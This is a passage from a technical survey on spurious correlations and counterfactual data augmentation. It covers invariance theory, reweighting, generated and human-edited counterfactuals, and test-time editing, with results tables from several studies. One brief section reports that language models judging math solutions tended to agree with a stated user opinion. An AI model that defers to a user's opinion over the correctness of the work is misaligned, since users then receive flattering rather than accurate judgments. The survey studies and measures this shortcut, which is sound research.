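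The label frequencies matter because of Bayes' rule. Suppose a phrase appears in 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones. If half of all reviews are positive, a review with the phrase has an 80% chance of being positive. If only 10% are positive, the chance is 31%. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) therefore defines the best anticausal predictor relative to a fixed set of label frequencies.

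Veitch and colleagues prove that the invariant classifier has the lowest worst-case error of any classifier under two further conditions. The association must be purely spurious, and each value of the nuisance must occur with more than one label. Any classifier that does better by using the nuisance under one correlation then does worse when the correlation is reversed.

If the association is not purely spurious, invariance can discard useful information. For example, reviewers might use the word "hilarious" for every good comedy and for nothing else, and a classifier might see only whether the word is present. Changing the genre of a good film would then add or remove the word, so an invariant classifier must ignore it. If half of all films are good, that classifier is right 50% of the time, while one that calls a film good exactly when the word appears is right more often in any setting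 that includes good comedies. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like this, on which the label partly depends, are more common in language tasks than purely spurious ones.

### What independence and correlation cannot show

A classifier can have the correct signature without being invariant. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows this with a nuisance and an outcome that each take the value 0 or 1. The example also works with a classifier's prediction as the outcome. Suppose that, at each value of the nuisance, the prediction copies the nuisance for half the examples and is the opposite for the other half. The prediction is then 1 half the time at either value, so it is independent of the nuisance, yet changing the nuisance would change every prediction. If the prediction were instead fixed at 0 for half the examples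 at each value and at 1 for the other half, the observed data would look the same, but changing the nuisance would not change any prediction.

Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions limits how many predictions would change if the nuisance were changed. However, the frequency of each prediction can set a limit. If a classifier predicts 0 for 90% of examples at either value of the nuisance, their formula implies that at most 20% of its predictions could change.

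They also prove that when all variables are discrete, invariant classifiers in almost all causal models use only variables that the nuisance doesn't affect. So if the nuisance affects every variable, only a constant classifier is invariant. "Almost all" means that a model with randomly chosen probabilities has zero probability of being an exception. People can still construct exceptions deliberately, as in the suffix experiment. There the nuisance affects the sentence as a whole, but a classifier that ignores the suffixes is invariant because the researchers changed nothing else.

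A feature's correlation with the label doesn't show whether it is a nuisance feature. In Eisenstein's toy example, reviews of pizza tend to be positive and reviews of sushi negative, so "pizza" predicts sentiment even though replacing it with "sushi" wouldn't change a review's sentiment. "Delicious" may also predict sentiment, but replacing it with "disappointing" does change the sentiment.

A word that matters can also have no correlation with the label. Suppose positive reviews say "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing" equally often, and negative reviews say "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious" equally often. "Delicious" then appears in half the reviews of each kind, but replacing it with "disappointing" in any of those reviews would reverse the verdict. Eisenstein concludes that identifying harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task.

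### What paired edits add

A paired edit provides two versions of the same example, so training can penalise any difference between the model's predictions for them, as Wang and colleagues did with coloured digits. Veitch and colleagues point out that this enforces counterfactual invariance directly, rather than through an independence condition that does not guarantee it. In the example from Fawkes and Evans, comparing the predictions for a single pair would show that the prediction changes with the nuisance.

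Exact pairs also remove the conflict between the two signatures. Suppose someone copies each of the 200 film reviews, changing the genre but keeping the verdict. This balances the collection, just as swapping landscapes balanced the cows and camels. A classifier that uses only the verdict is still right every time, and it now satisfies both $f(X) \perp Z$ and $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$.

The direction of causation determines whether an edited copy should keep its label. In an anticausal task, changing the nuisance does not affect the label, so the original label remains correct. The edit must produce the text that the same label would have caused with a different nuisance.

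In a causal task, the edit must also leave every cause of the label unchanged. If an enthusiastic reviewer had been gloomy, the review might have been shorter and earned fewer votes, so the full counterfactual might need a new label. Tan and colleagues therefore also assume that, in causal tasks, changing the nuisance would not change the label. An editor could instead change the tone and keep the length. This preserves the label and lets the classifier keep using length, but it makes the classifier invariant only to tone.

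Exact pairs are hard to make. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies independence penalties to models that score a language model's responses, and gives the example of turning a response of length 100 into a counterfactual one of length 50. Veitch and colleagues swapped only adjectives on two fixed lists, so their edits missed sentiment expressed in other ways. Generative models can make broader edits, but they may also change features that should stay the same.

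## Counterfactuals produced by a model: gains and errors

A generative model that rewrites a whole text or image must infer how that particular example would have looked if the nuisance feature had been different, which takes more than setting the feature to a new value. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) warns that automatic rewriting methods generally lack a formal analysis of how the data arose, so they may miss some spurious correlations and introduce new ones.

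Computing a true counterfactual takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the hidden circumstances of the example from what we observe. Action sets the chosen variable to its new value. Prediction then computes the result, keeping the inferred circumstances fixed. In the earlier case with $Y := 3X + U$, a single observation fixed the noise at exactly 0.5. More often, several circumstances fit the observation. If a medical note doesn't mention blood pressure, it may have been normal, or this doctor may never write it down. If a doctor who always records blood pressure had written the note, it would have included a figure, but we can't tell from the original note what that figure would be.

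### Notes that another caregiver would have written

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) study this problem with hospital notes in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*. Hospitals often send patients with certain conditions to particular caregivers, so a classifier can learn to recognise the caregiver's writing style instead of the condition. It then fails at another hospital, where different caregivers treat those patients. In the causal model, the condition $y$ determines the medical content of the note, the caregiver $k$ determines the style, and the correlation between $y$ and $k$ may change arbitrarily.

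The ideal training set would contain every patient's note as each of the $K$ caregivers would have written it, always with the original label. The training error would then be

$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell\big(f(\hat{x}_i(k)),\, y_i\big)$$

where $\hat{x}_i(k)$ is the estimated note by caregiver $k$ about patient $i$, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. If the estimates are exact, style no longer gives any information about the condition. Feder and colleagues show that the best classifier for such data also has the lowest worst-case error over all ways of assigning caregivers to patients, provided that the medical content can be recovered from the note.

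### Augmentation against reweighting

Reweighting can produce the same balance without any new notes. It multiplies the penalty for each note by

$$w = \frac{P(y)\,P(k)}{P(y,k)}$$

so that rare combinations of condition and caregiver count for more. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 notes, two equally common conditions and two caregivers, each of whom handles 90% of the cases of one condition. The 900 notes with the usual combinations get a weight of 0.56, and the other 100 get a weight of 5. Half of the total weight now rests on 100 notes, so any peculiarities in them have a large effect.

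The mean squared weight measures this loss of information. If the usual combinations make up a proportion $q$ of the notes, it is

$$\sum_{y,k}\frac{P(y)^2P(k)^2}{P(y,k)} = \frac{1}{4q(1-q)}$$

At $q = 0.9$ this is 2.8, so the 1,000 notes are worth roughly 360 balanced ones. At $q = 0.99$ it is 25, and they are worth about 40.

Feder and colleagues compare upper bounds on the error in balanced data. For a given classifier, each bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

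$$\begin{aligned}
\text{reweighting:}\quad & \text{weighted training error} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2\log(1/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{d_\infty\log(1/\delta)}{N}\\
\text{augmentation:}\quad & \text{augmented training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}} + D + \lambda
\end{aligned}$$

Here $d_2$ is the mean squared weight and $d_\infty$ is the largest weight. The printed formula for these quantities swaps the observed and balanced frequencies. With that formula, $d_2$ would stay below 2 in this example even as the rare combinations disappeared.

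$D$ is the average distance between the distributions of generated notes and true counterfactual notes. In the version proved in the appendix, $\lambda$ is the ideal classifier's error on the generated notes plus its error on the true ones. If the counterfactuals are exact, the bound needs neither term, because the expected error on the generated notes is then the same as the error in balanced data. With 1,000 notes and $\delta = 0.05$, the amounts added to the training error are:

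| Share of notes with the usual combinations | Reweighting | Augmentation with exact counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no correlation) | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 0.54 | 0.05 |

These are bounds on the error rather than the errors themselves, and the difference in the first row comes only from the inequalities used. Still, a stronger correlation does make reweighting less reliable, but it does not affect exact counterfactuals.

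When counterfactuals are inexact, more data may not help, because $D$ and $\lambda$ don't shrink as $N$ grows. Feder and colleagues tested this in a simulation by moving the nuisance features only part of the way to their new values. With enough training examples, reweighting overtook augmentation that moved the features about 20% of the way. Augmentation that moved them about 30% of the way gave the best accuracy in that comparison, 84.9% with 1,999 examples, while a classifier that used only the causal features reached 93.4%.

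A small $D$ doesn't guarantee useful notes either. A generator that gave each patient a random note in the right caregiver's style could match the distribution perfectly while describing the wrong patients. This would make $\lambda$ large in the bound. One can detect the problem by comparing generated and real notes separately for each condition.

### Estimating the missing notes

Suppose one caregiver mostly treats patients with high blood pressure and always records the readings. A model prompted to imitate this caregiver might add a high reading to every note, even though the high readings reflect the patients rather than the caregiver's writing style. Feder and colleagues therefore use auxiliary data, such as medications, laboratory results and vital signs. They assume that among patients with the same auxiliary data, the choice of caregiver is unrelated to what each caregiver would have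 written.

One method finds notes by the target caregiver about similar patients and asks a language model to rewrite the original in their style. The other borrows difference-in-differences from economics, and works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the notes. It starts from an earlier note about the same patient and adds the change seen in a similar patient:

$$\hat{x}_i(k) = x_{i,\text{earlier}} + (x_j - x_{j,\text{earlier}})$$

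Patient $j$ had the same caregiver as patient $i$ at first, but caregiver $k$ wrote $j$'s final note. If one number in $j$'s embedding rose from 1.5 to 2.2, and the same number was 2.0 in $i$'s earlier note, the estimate for $i$ is 2.0 + 0.7 = 2.7. The earlier note supplies the information about the patient that abduction requires. However, the formula doesn't use $i$'s actual final note, so it misses any later complication that the auxiliary data don't record.

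Reweighting and matching both include the condition when measuring how similar patients are. They therefore need at least one note by the target caregiver about someone with the same condition, and such notes are scarce when the correlation is strong. Augmentation's advantage comes from the assumption that a caregiver's style carries over between similar patients, and Feder and colleagues stress that the generated notes are not simply more data.

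In the main test, classifiers trained on notes from a Boston hospital were tested on notes from other institutions. Difference-in-differences raised precision (the share of reported conditions that were correct) by more than 7 percentage points and recall (the share of actual conditions found) by more than 8. It did not help on notes from the original hospital. In a related task, finding personal details left in notes, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 66.9 with plain training, 70.0 with reweighting and 71.9 with augmentation.

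They tested the rewriting method on restaurant reviews, using GPT-4 as the editor. They selected reviews so that mentioning food correlated with the overall rating (0.72), a correlation that did not hold in the test data.

| Training data | Accuracy without the added correlation | Accuracy when the correlation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Reweighted reviews | 0.84 | 0.68 |
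| Rewritten in the style of a random review | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Rewritten in the style of a review with matching ratings | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Matching ratings, opposite food mention | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The last method changed the nuisance feature on purpose and did best. It also produced 2,537 new reviews, compared with 1,000 and 926 for the other two rewriting methods, so some of its advantage may come from the larger number of reviews.

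### Guessing the most likely context

An editor that doesn't know the hidden circumstances might assume the most likely ones. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, call such an editor, whether a person or a program, a context-guessing machine. They prove that its edits can leave a classifier dependent on the nuisance feature.

The proof uses the equation $X = Z + 2U$, which we can illustrate with product reviews. $X$ is the tone of the review. $Z$ is the reviewer's opinion of the product, 1 if they liked it and −1 otherwise, with equal probability. $U$ is the reviewer's usual manner: gloomy (−1), neutral (0) or gushing (1), with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The task is to predict whether readers will find the review helpful, and $Z$ is a nuisance feature.

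A review with tone 1 came either from a neutral reviewer who liked the product (probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1) or from a gushing reviewer who disliked it (probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). The editor uses the more likely explanation, so it changes dislike to like and produces a review with tone 3. But if the reviewer was neutral, the correct counterfactual has tone −1, which the editor never produces.

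| Original tone | Most likely explanation | Edited tone | Possible counterfactual tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | Gloomy, disliked it | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | Gloomy, liked it | −3 | −3 or 1 |
| 1 | Gushing, disliked it | 3 | 3 or −1 |
| 3 | Gushing, liked it | 1 | 1 |

The edits connect −3 with −1 and 1 with 3, but never a negative tone with a positive one. A classifier that labels every positive-sounding review helpful makes the same prediction before and after every edit, so a penalty for inconsistent predictions would not correct it. But for neutral reviewers, who write 20% of the reviews, a change of opinion would reverse the prediction. The full set of counterfactuals connects all four tones, so the predictions of a classifier that is invariant across them cannot depend on tone.

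Mouli and colleagues also give the example of sarcastic reviewers, who sound positive about products they dislike and neutral about products they like. An editor who assumes a positive review is sincere never produces the neutral version. This example is less convincing, because a neutral review can only come from a sarcastic reviewer who liked the product. Editing one correctly gives a positive review, which restores the missing connection between the two, so the failure occurs only if the training data contain no neutral reviews.

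Their remedy is to produce edits under all likely contexts, or to draw contexts at random according to their probabilities. For a review with tone 1, the editor would assume a neutral reviewer a third of the time. Recording the nuisance feature also helps. If we know the reviewer liked the product, a tone of 1 can only come from a neutral reviewer. Hospital notes have this advantage because the writer's name is on each one.

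### Generating images from confounded data

Generated images pose a similar problem, because a generator trained on confounded pictures may learn the confounding too. Reddy and colleagues measure confounding between the causal feature $Z_0$ and a nuisance feature $Z_i$ as twice their mutual information, $2I(Z_0; Z_i)$, where mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. In the earlier collection of 200 photographs, the mutual information between animal and landscape is 0.53 bits, so the confounding is 1.06 bits.

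Intervening on the causal feature, the nuisance feature or both provably reduces the confounding to zero, but only among the generated pictures. Keeping the original photographs and adding one copy of each with a random landscape would reduce it only to 0.24 bits.

Reddy and colleagues intervened only on the causal feature so that they wouldn't have to identify and change every nuisance feature. Besides the three sets of digits with misleading correlations, they used celebrity photographs in which hair colour was correlated with sex. They trained their generators on the part of each set without the misleading correlation. The table gives accuracy on test pictures without the added correlations.

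| Method (accuracy, %) | Coloured digits | Digits on coloured backgrounds | Textured digits | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 69.8 | 50.1 | 41.8 | 91.2 |
| Repeating the unconfounded pictures | 75.4 | 57.4 | 45.5 | 92.6 |
| Conditional GAN | 61.3 | 41.0 | 17.5 | 90.8 |
| Conditional VAE | 69.3 | 51.6 | 31.9 | 91.3 |
| Conditional diffusion model | 80.3 | 73.8 | 62.7 | 94.7 |

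The three generators simulate the same intervention, but only the diffusion model beat simple repetition on all four datasets. The GAN was worse than plain training on all of them. A weak generator can therefore do more harm than the correlation it was meant to remove, even when it simulates the right intervention.

### Counterfactual and newly sampled X-rays

A generator can alter a real image or create a new one. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) compares the two methods on diagnosing pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) from chest X-rays. The training images were selected so that the diagnosis was correlated with sex. At a bias of 0.95, for example, 95% of the men were healthy and 95% of the women had the disease. One synthetic image was then added for each real image, with the correlation reversed among the synthetic images.

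They measured performance by AUC, the percentage chance that a classifier gives a random diseased image a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 50. These are the results for generators that used a causal graph, on test images without the added correlation:

| Training images with labels | Bias | No augmentation | Newly sampled images | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
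| 100% | 0.5 (none) | 91.4 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| 100% | 0.95 | 81.8 | 83.1 | 84.3 |
| 100% | 1 | 50.3 | 51.8 | 52.7 |
| 1% | 0.5 (none) | 78.3 | 87.2 | 83.7 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 72.8 | 76.2 | 74.7 |

With all the labels available, a bias of 0.95 lowered the classifier's performance by 9.6 points, and counterfactual images recovered only 2.5 of them. At a bias of 1, every man in the training data was healthy and every woman was ill, and no augmentation raised the AUC much above chance. The generator had no examples of diseased men or healthy women from which to learn the difference between sex and disease.

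When only 1% of the images had labels, augmentation helped most on data with no bias to remove. Much of its benefit in that setting must therefore come from something other than breaking the correlation. New images also worked better than counterfactual ones. Ibrahim and colleagues found that counterfactuals looked more realistic but were less varied, because each was a version of an existing image.

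They also compared ways of deciding what else should change when the diagnosis does. Their causal graph has arrows from age to pleural effusion and from both to lung volume, so adding an effusion should shrink the lungs but not change the patient's age. A generator that keeps everything else fixed leaves lung volume unchanged, while one that follows correlations in both directions changes the lungs but also makes the patient look older, because patients with effusions are older on average (63.1 years against 58.7).

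On X-rays from a different collection, the AUC gap between the best and worst age groups was 8.7 points without augmentation. Counterfactuals from the causal generator reduced the gap to 6.7 points, while those from the correlation-based generator reduced it only to 7.7. But the causal method needs the right graph. When the researchers reversed the graph's arrows in a test with coloured digits, the causal method did no better, for each change, than the worse of the other two methods.

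### Editing after training

All these methods change the training data. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, instead edit the input after the model has been trained. For each new text $x$, an editor produces a version $\tau(x,s)$ for every value $s$ of the spurious feature. The trained model $M$ scores each version, and the final prediction is a weighted average:

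$$f(x) = \sum_s w_s(x)\, M(\tau(x,s))$$

One task is to decide whether a short biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, with gender as the spurious feature. In the training data, 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. Suppose a biography's job details alone would justify an 80% probability of "paralegal", or odds of 4 to 1. A model that has learned the training data perfectly divides these odds by 19 for the male version of the biography and multiplies them by 19 for the female version, which gives probabilities of 17% and 99%.

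Weighting the two predictions equally gives 58%, which no longer depends on the person's gender but is too low. The ideal weights are the probabilities of each gender given the job details. Here the weight for a man is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23%, which leaves 77% for a woman. The weighted average is then 0.23 × 17% + 0.77 × 99% = 80%, which is correct. Matton and colleagues prove that any fixed weights rank the texts in the same order as the ideal ones, so equal weights distort the probabilities but not the AUC.

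The ideal weights depend on the training data, which users usually can't see. A language model that has also learned to predict the training texts can estimate these weights, because it gives a higher probability to the version that would have been more common in training.

In the other task, the model judged whether a solution to a math problem was correct, and the spurious feature was a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. Matton and colleagues trained six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on these correlations and reversed them in the test data. Some models learned to predict the whole text and others only the answer.

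| Method (average AUC) | Mathematics, whole text | Occupation, whole text | Mathematics, answer only | Occupation, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 6.2 | 27.1 | 7.7 | 37.8 |
| Edits with equal weights | 70.0 | 91.3 | 67.6 | 94.5 |
| Edits with estimated weights | 74.5 | 93.0 | 65.4 | 81.4 |
| Training on balanced data, no editing | 68.8 | 93.8 | 79.1 | 94.5 |

An AUC far below 50 means the model followed the shortcut and usually ranked the texts backwards. Editing the texts corrected most of this backward ranking without retraining or labels. The estimated weights helped only when the model had learned to predict the whole text, as the theory suggests. In the occupation task, much of the test set came from the same kind of automatic edit that the method uses, which may have made the editing easier.

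Editing also helped models that had not been trained on these correlations. On the mathematics task, equal weights raised their AUC from 11.3 to 60.9, so these models already tended to agree with the user. The gain on occupations was much smaller, from 76.2 to 79.2.

The mathematics results also show a limit of editing models after training. Among models trained only on answers, editing with equal weights gave an AUC of 79.6 when the training correlation was moderate (75%), about the same as balanced training. With the 95% correlation, it gave only 67.6, probably because the stronger shortcut made learning to check solutions less necessary. Editing can remove the influence of the user's opinion, but it can't add a skill the model never learned. Balancing the data before training can encourage the model to learn that skill, but it requires labelled examples and retraining.

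Editing at test time instead requires an editor and several predictions for every input, and someone still has to name the shortcut. It also loses accuracy if the correlation in the training data persists in the test data. In that case, equal weights lowered the AUC of the whole-text models from 96.1 to 70.0 on mathematics and from 98.8 to 91.2 on occupations.

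## Human-edited counterfactual text and what training on it does

People can also write the counterfactuals, as they did with film reviews for Kaushik and colleagues. These edits flip the label, so nobody had to list the nuisance features in advance.

### How people made the edits

The researchers started from IMDb, a standard collection of 50,000 film reviews. They excluded the longest 20%, which would have taken too long to edit, and sampled 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative. They recruited editors on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They gave each editor a review and the opposite label, and asked them to revise the review to fit that label, keep it coherent and avoid unnecessary changes.

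Two editors revised each review. Over four weeks the researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, usually because the verdict had not changed or the text was spam. That left 60 reviews without a usable revision. The researchers kept one randomly chosen revision of each remaining review, which gave 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

In one review, an editor changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The editor kept the words "sports movie", so they now appear in both a negative and a positive review. Other editors suggested sarcasm by putting quotation marks around "thriller-drama", or wrote that the world of Atlantis "is supposed to be" fantastic.

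Two editors of the same review usually changed different words. Kaushik and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of positions both editors changed by the number that at least one of them changed. If each editor changes ten words and four of them coincide, the overlap is 4/16, or 25%. The average was 25.5%, falling from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest. An editor can reverse a long review in many ways, and one revision shows only some of the words that express its verdict.

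The same project edited examples of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise), if true, makes another (the hypothesis) true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", an editor changed the entailed hypothesis "Students are indoors" to the contradiction "Students are on the soccer field". Editors rewrote each hypothesis twice, once for each of the other two labels, and did the same with each premise. Three other workers checked each result, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. This added 6,664 edited pairs to the 1,666 original training pairs.

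Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 for each revision and $0.15 for each check. The whole collection cost $10,778.14.

### Why "horror" stops predicting a bad review

A linear classifier trained on the original reviews treated "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. Editors had no reason to change either word, so each review that mentioned "horror" gained a copy with the same word and the opposite verdict. This removed the correlation between word and verdict, as turning cows into camels removed the one between landscape and animal, and a classifier trained on the combined data stopped relying on "horror".

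The passages that editors left unchanged contain clues to the original verdict. When the researchers deleted the edited passages from the training reviews, a small recurrent network, which reads text word by word, still classified 60.2% of complete reviews correctly.

Editors also leave traces in the text, and BERT could tell revised reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time. A network could therefore learn that "horror" indicates a bad review in ordinary text and a good one in text that looks edited.

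| Training reviews (accuracy, %) | Recurrent network, original reviews | Recurrent network, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 revisions | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both | 81.7 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,414 originals | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

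The recurrent network trained on original reviews did little better than chance on the revised ones. Training on both kinds raised its accuracy to 92.0% on the revised reviews and 81.7% on the originals (81.5% in the paper's table). Training on eleven times as many originals didn't have the same effect. BERT had much less to gain, perhaps because it had already been trained on a great deal of other text in which the film-review shortcuts don't hold. On ordinary reviews, it did slightly worse when trained with the edits than with an equal number of originals.

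High scores on the revised reviews partly reflect the editors' habits, so unedited text is a better test. Editors often inserted plain words such as "great", "best" and "bad", and a simple linear model trained only on revisions scored 91.2% on other revisions, compared with 80.0% when trained and tested on originals.

### Products, tweets and restaurants

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tested classifiers trained on film reviews on Amazon product reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp reviews, with equal numbers of positive and negative texts. Every training set had about 3,400 reviews. They also tried four automatic style-transfer methods, published between 2017 and 2020, which are supposed to reverse a text's sentiment while keeping its content. These are the results for BERT:

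| Training reviews (accuracy, %) | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 80.0 | 72.6 | 84.3 |
| Originals and human edits | 83.3 | 82.8 | 86.6 |
| Originals and automatic edits (range of four methods) | 61.8–78.4 | 62.7–79.3 | 77.1–84.7 |

The researchers repeated this with three simpler classifiers. Training with human edits worked better than training with an equal number of extra originals in all 12 comparisons, by 1.7 to 10.2 percentage points. This is the best evidence that the edits do more than teach a classifier to recognise edited text.

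Human edits also beat the automatic ones in every comparison. The paper describes training on the automatic edits as often better than training on originals alone, but this was true in only 8 of the 48 comparisons in its table, so for most classifiers the automatic edits were worse than collecting more reviews. An automatic edit that fails to reverse a review's sentiment adds a wrong label, and one that changes the subject along with the sentiment leaves the old correlations in place. The study also replaced words with random noise to find out why human edits help.

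### Sexism and hate speech

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, extended the comparison to abusive posts. They replaced half of the training data with edited examples, keeping its size the same. For sexism, where the collection only had edits that made sexist posts harmless, they replaced a quarter. The scores are macro F1 for BERT, from 0 to 100.

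| Task | Same source, originals | Same source, with edits | New source, originals | New source, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 89 | 85 | 83 | 85 |
| Sexism | 84 | 81 | 56 | 66 |
| Hate speech | 98 | 93 | 63 | 66 |

In all three tasks, training on the edited text lowered scores on familiar data and raised them on unfamiliar data, as expected if the classifiers had stopped relying on shortcuts that worked only on the familiar data.

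But the sexism classifier may have learned a new shortcut. One editor changed "Females should not commentate on sport" to "AI should not commentate on sport", and 79% of the sexism edits changed a gendered word. Edits like this one remove women from the harmless copies. A classifier can then learn that any mention of women suggests sexism, although a post is sexist because of what it claims about women.

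A second study, *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022), checked for this using only posts that mention gender or another identity. When the training data included edited posts, BERT missed 33% of sexist posts instead of 64%, but wrongly flagged 37% of harmless ones instead of 16%. For hate speech, it missed 24% instead of 44% and wrongly flagged 43% instead of 36%. The harmless posts can include people's reports of abuse they have suffered, so wrongly flagging them could silence the people moderation is meant to protect.

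The result was the opposite on HateCheck, a set of short test cases for hate-speech detectors, where training on the edits reduced BERT's false alarms from 24% to 8%. More than half of the hate-speech edits had changed emotional words, and after training on them the classifier correctly labeled sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as not hateful. For hate speech, training on a mixture of edits caused fewer false alarms than training on edits to identity words alone. Joshi and He, whom Sen and colleagues cite, likewise found that varied edits are crucial in inference and question answering.

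### Inference: better on edited pairs, no better on new ones

Crowd workers who write hypotheses fall into habits, such as using "no" or "never" for contradictions. As a result, a classifier that never sees the premise can label 69% of the pairs in SNLI, a standard inference collection, correctly. Editing the premises makes this shortcut useless, because the same hypothesis then appears with all three labels. Kaushik and colleagues compared BERT models trained on equal numbers of pairs:

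| Training pairs (accuracy, %) | Original pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 1,700 originals and 6,600 edits | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

Training with the edits lowered accuracy by about 4 points on ordinary pairs and raised it by 20 points on pairs with edited premises, where even a model trained on 500,000 original pairs did worse. A recurrent network given only the hypotheses correctly labeled 44.0% of the original pairs after training on the edited collection, compared with 60.2% after training on an equal number of original pairs.

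However, none of these pairs came from a new source. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the same 8,300 pairs and tested it on MNLI, an inference dataset with premises from ten kinds of text. The model did better when trained on the edited collection than on its 1,700 original pairs alone, but no better than when trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs.

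It did worse than both on a test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the hypothesis's truth. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. Kaushik and colleagues' word counts fit this explanation, since "no" is among the words that editors most often inserted when turning a hypothesis into a contradiction. Adding "no" in this way follows all three instructions but still creates a spurious correlation.

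Huang and colleagues also found fewer distinct four-word sequences in the edited collection (42,500) than in the ordinary one (60,200), because an edited sentence repeats most of its original. Each edited pair therefore teaches a model less about the variety of language, which could cancel out the benefit of weaker shortcuts.

### Cost and the choice of comparison

Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, asked when edits are worth paying for. Crowd workers edited questions from BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions about short passages. They changed up to four words of each question, preferably in a way that changed the answer, and other workers checked the results. This turned about 4,000 questions into 17,000.

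If a new question costs 1 unit and an edited one costs $r$, then a cluster of $c$ questions (one original and its edits) costs $1 + (c-1)r$, and a budget $b$ buys

$$C = \frac{b}{1 + (c-1)\,r}$$

clusters. With a budget of 1,500 and clusters of four, $r = 1$ buys 375 clusters, or 1,500 questions in all. At $r = 1/3$ the same money buys 750 clusters, or 3,000 questions.

When edits cost as much as new questions, cluster size made no difference on two of the three test sets. Edits were better value when they cost at most 60% as much as new questions. Khashabi and colleagues paid about $0.20 for each edited question and estimate that a new one typically costs $0.60. At that ratio, they estimate an advantage of about 10% on questions that experts had edited and 5% on questions from another collection.

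Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in what they compare. Adding edited examples to a fixed set of originals helped in the experiments on reviews, inference and questions, but it also gave the model more data. Compared with an equal number of new examples, edits clearly helped with sentiment and sexism in unfamiliar text, but did not help with inference and mostly did not help with questions.

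The task can explain part of that difference. Amazon's appliances and gift cards have no film genres, so relying on "horror" doesn't help a classifier there. MNLI's hypotheses, however, came from crowd workers through much the same process as SNLI's. If the workers fell into the same habits, the old shortcuts still work on MNLI, and a model that no longer uses them loses the accuracy they provided. The follow-up by Kaushik and colleagues similarly notes that a link between genre and sentiment learned from book reviews would fail on kitchen appliances but might hold for audiobooks. Inference also draws on a wider range of words than judging a review does, so the loss of variety probably matters more.

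The relative cost of edits also depends on the task. Film reviews come with their writers' ratings, so thousands of labelled originals cost almost nothing, whereas each edit cost $0.65. Edits are worth buying only if the classifier must work on something other than film reviews, because on ordinary film reviews BERT was more accurate when trained on 19,000 originals (93.2%) than on a mix of 3,414 originals and edits (88.5%). For natural language inference, Huang and colleagues see no obvious reason to buy edits as training data, because they assume that editing a pair takes about as long as writing one and so saves no money.

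### Edits as tests

Huang and colleagues still recommend such edits for testing. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked specialists, usually the dataset's own creators, to make small changes to test examples. Most of these changes altered the correct answer. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set. A rule based only on nuisance features gives the same answer to an original and its label-flipped version, so it gets only one of them right.

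They did this for ten datasets, including these four, using models that were among the best at the time:

| Task (score, %) | Original examples | Edited examples | Whole set correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Yes/no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Statements about pairs of photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

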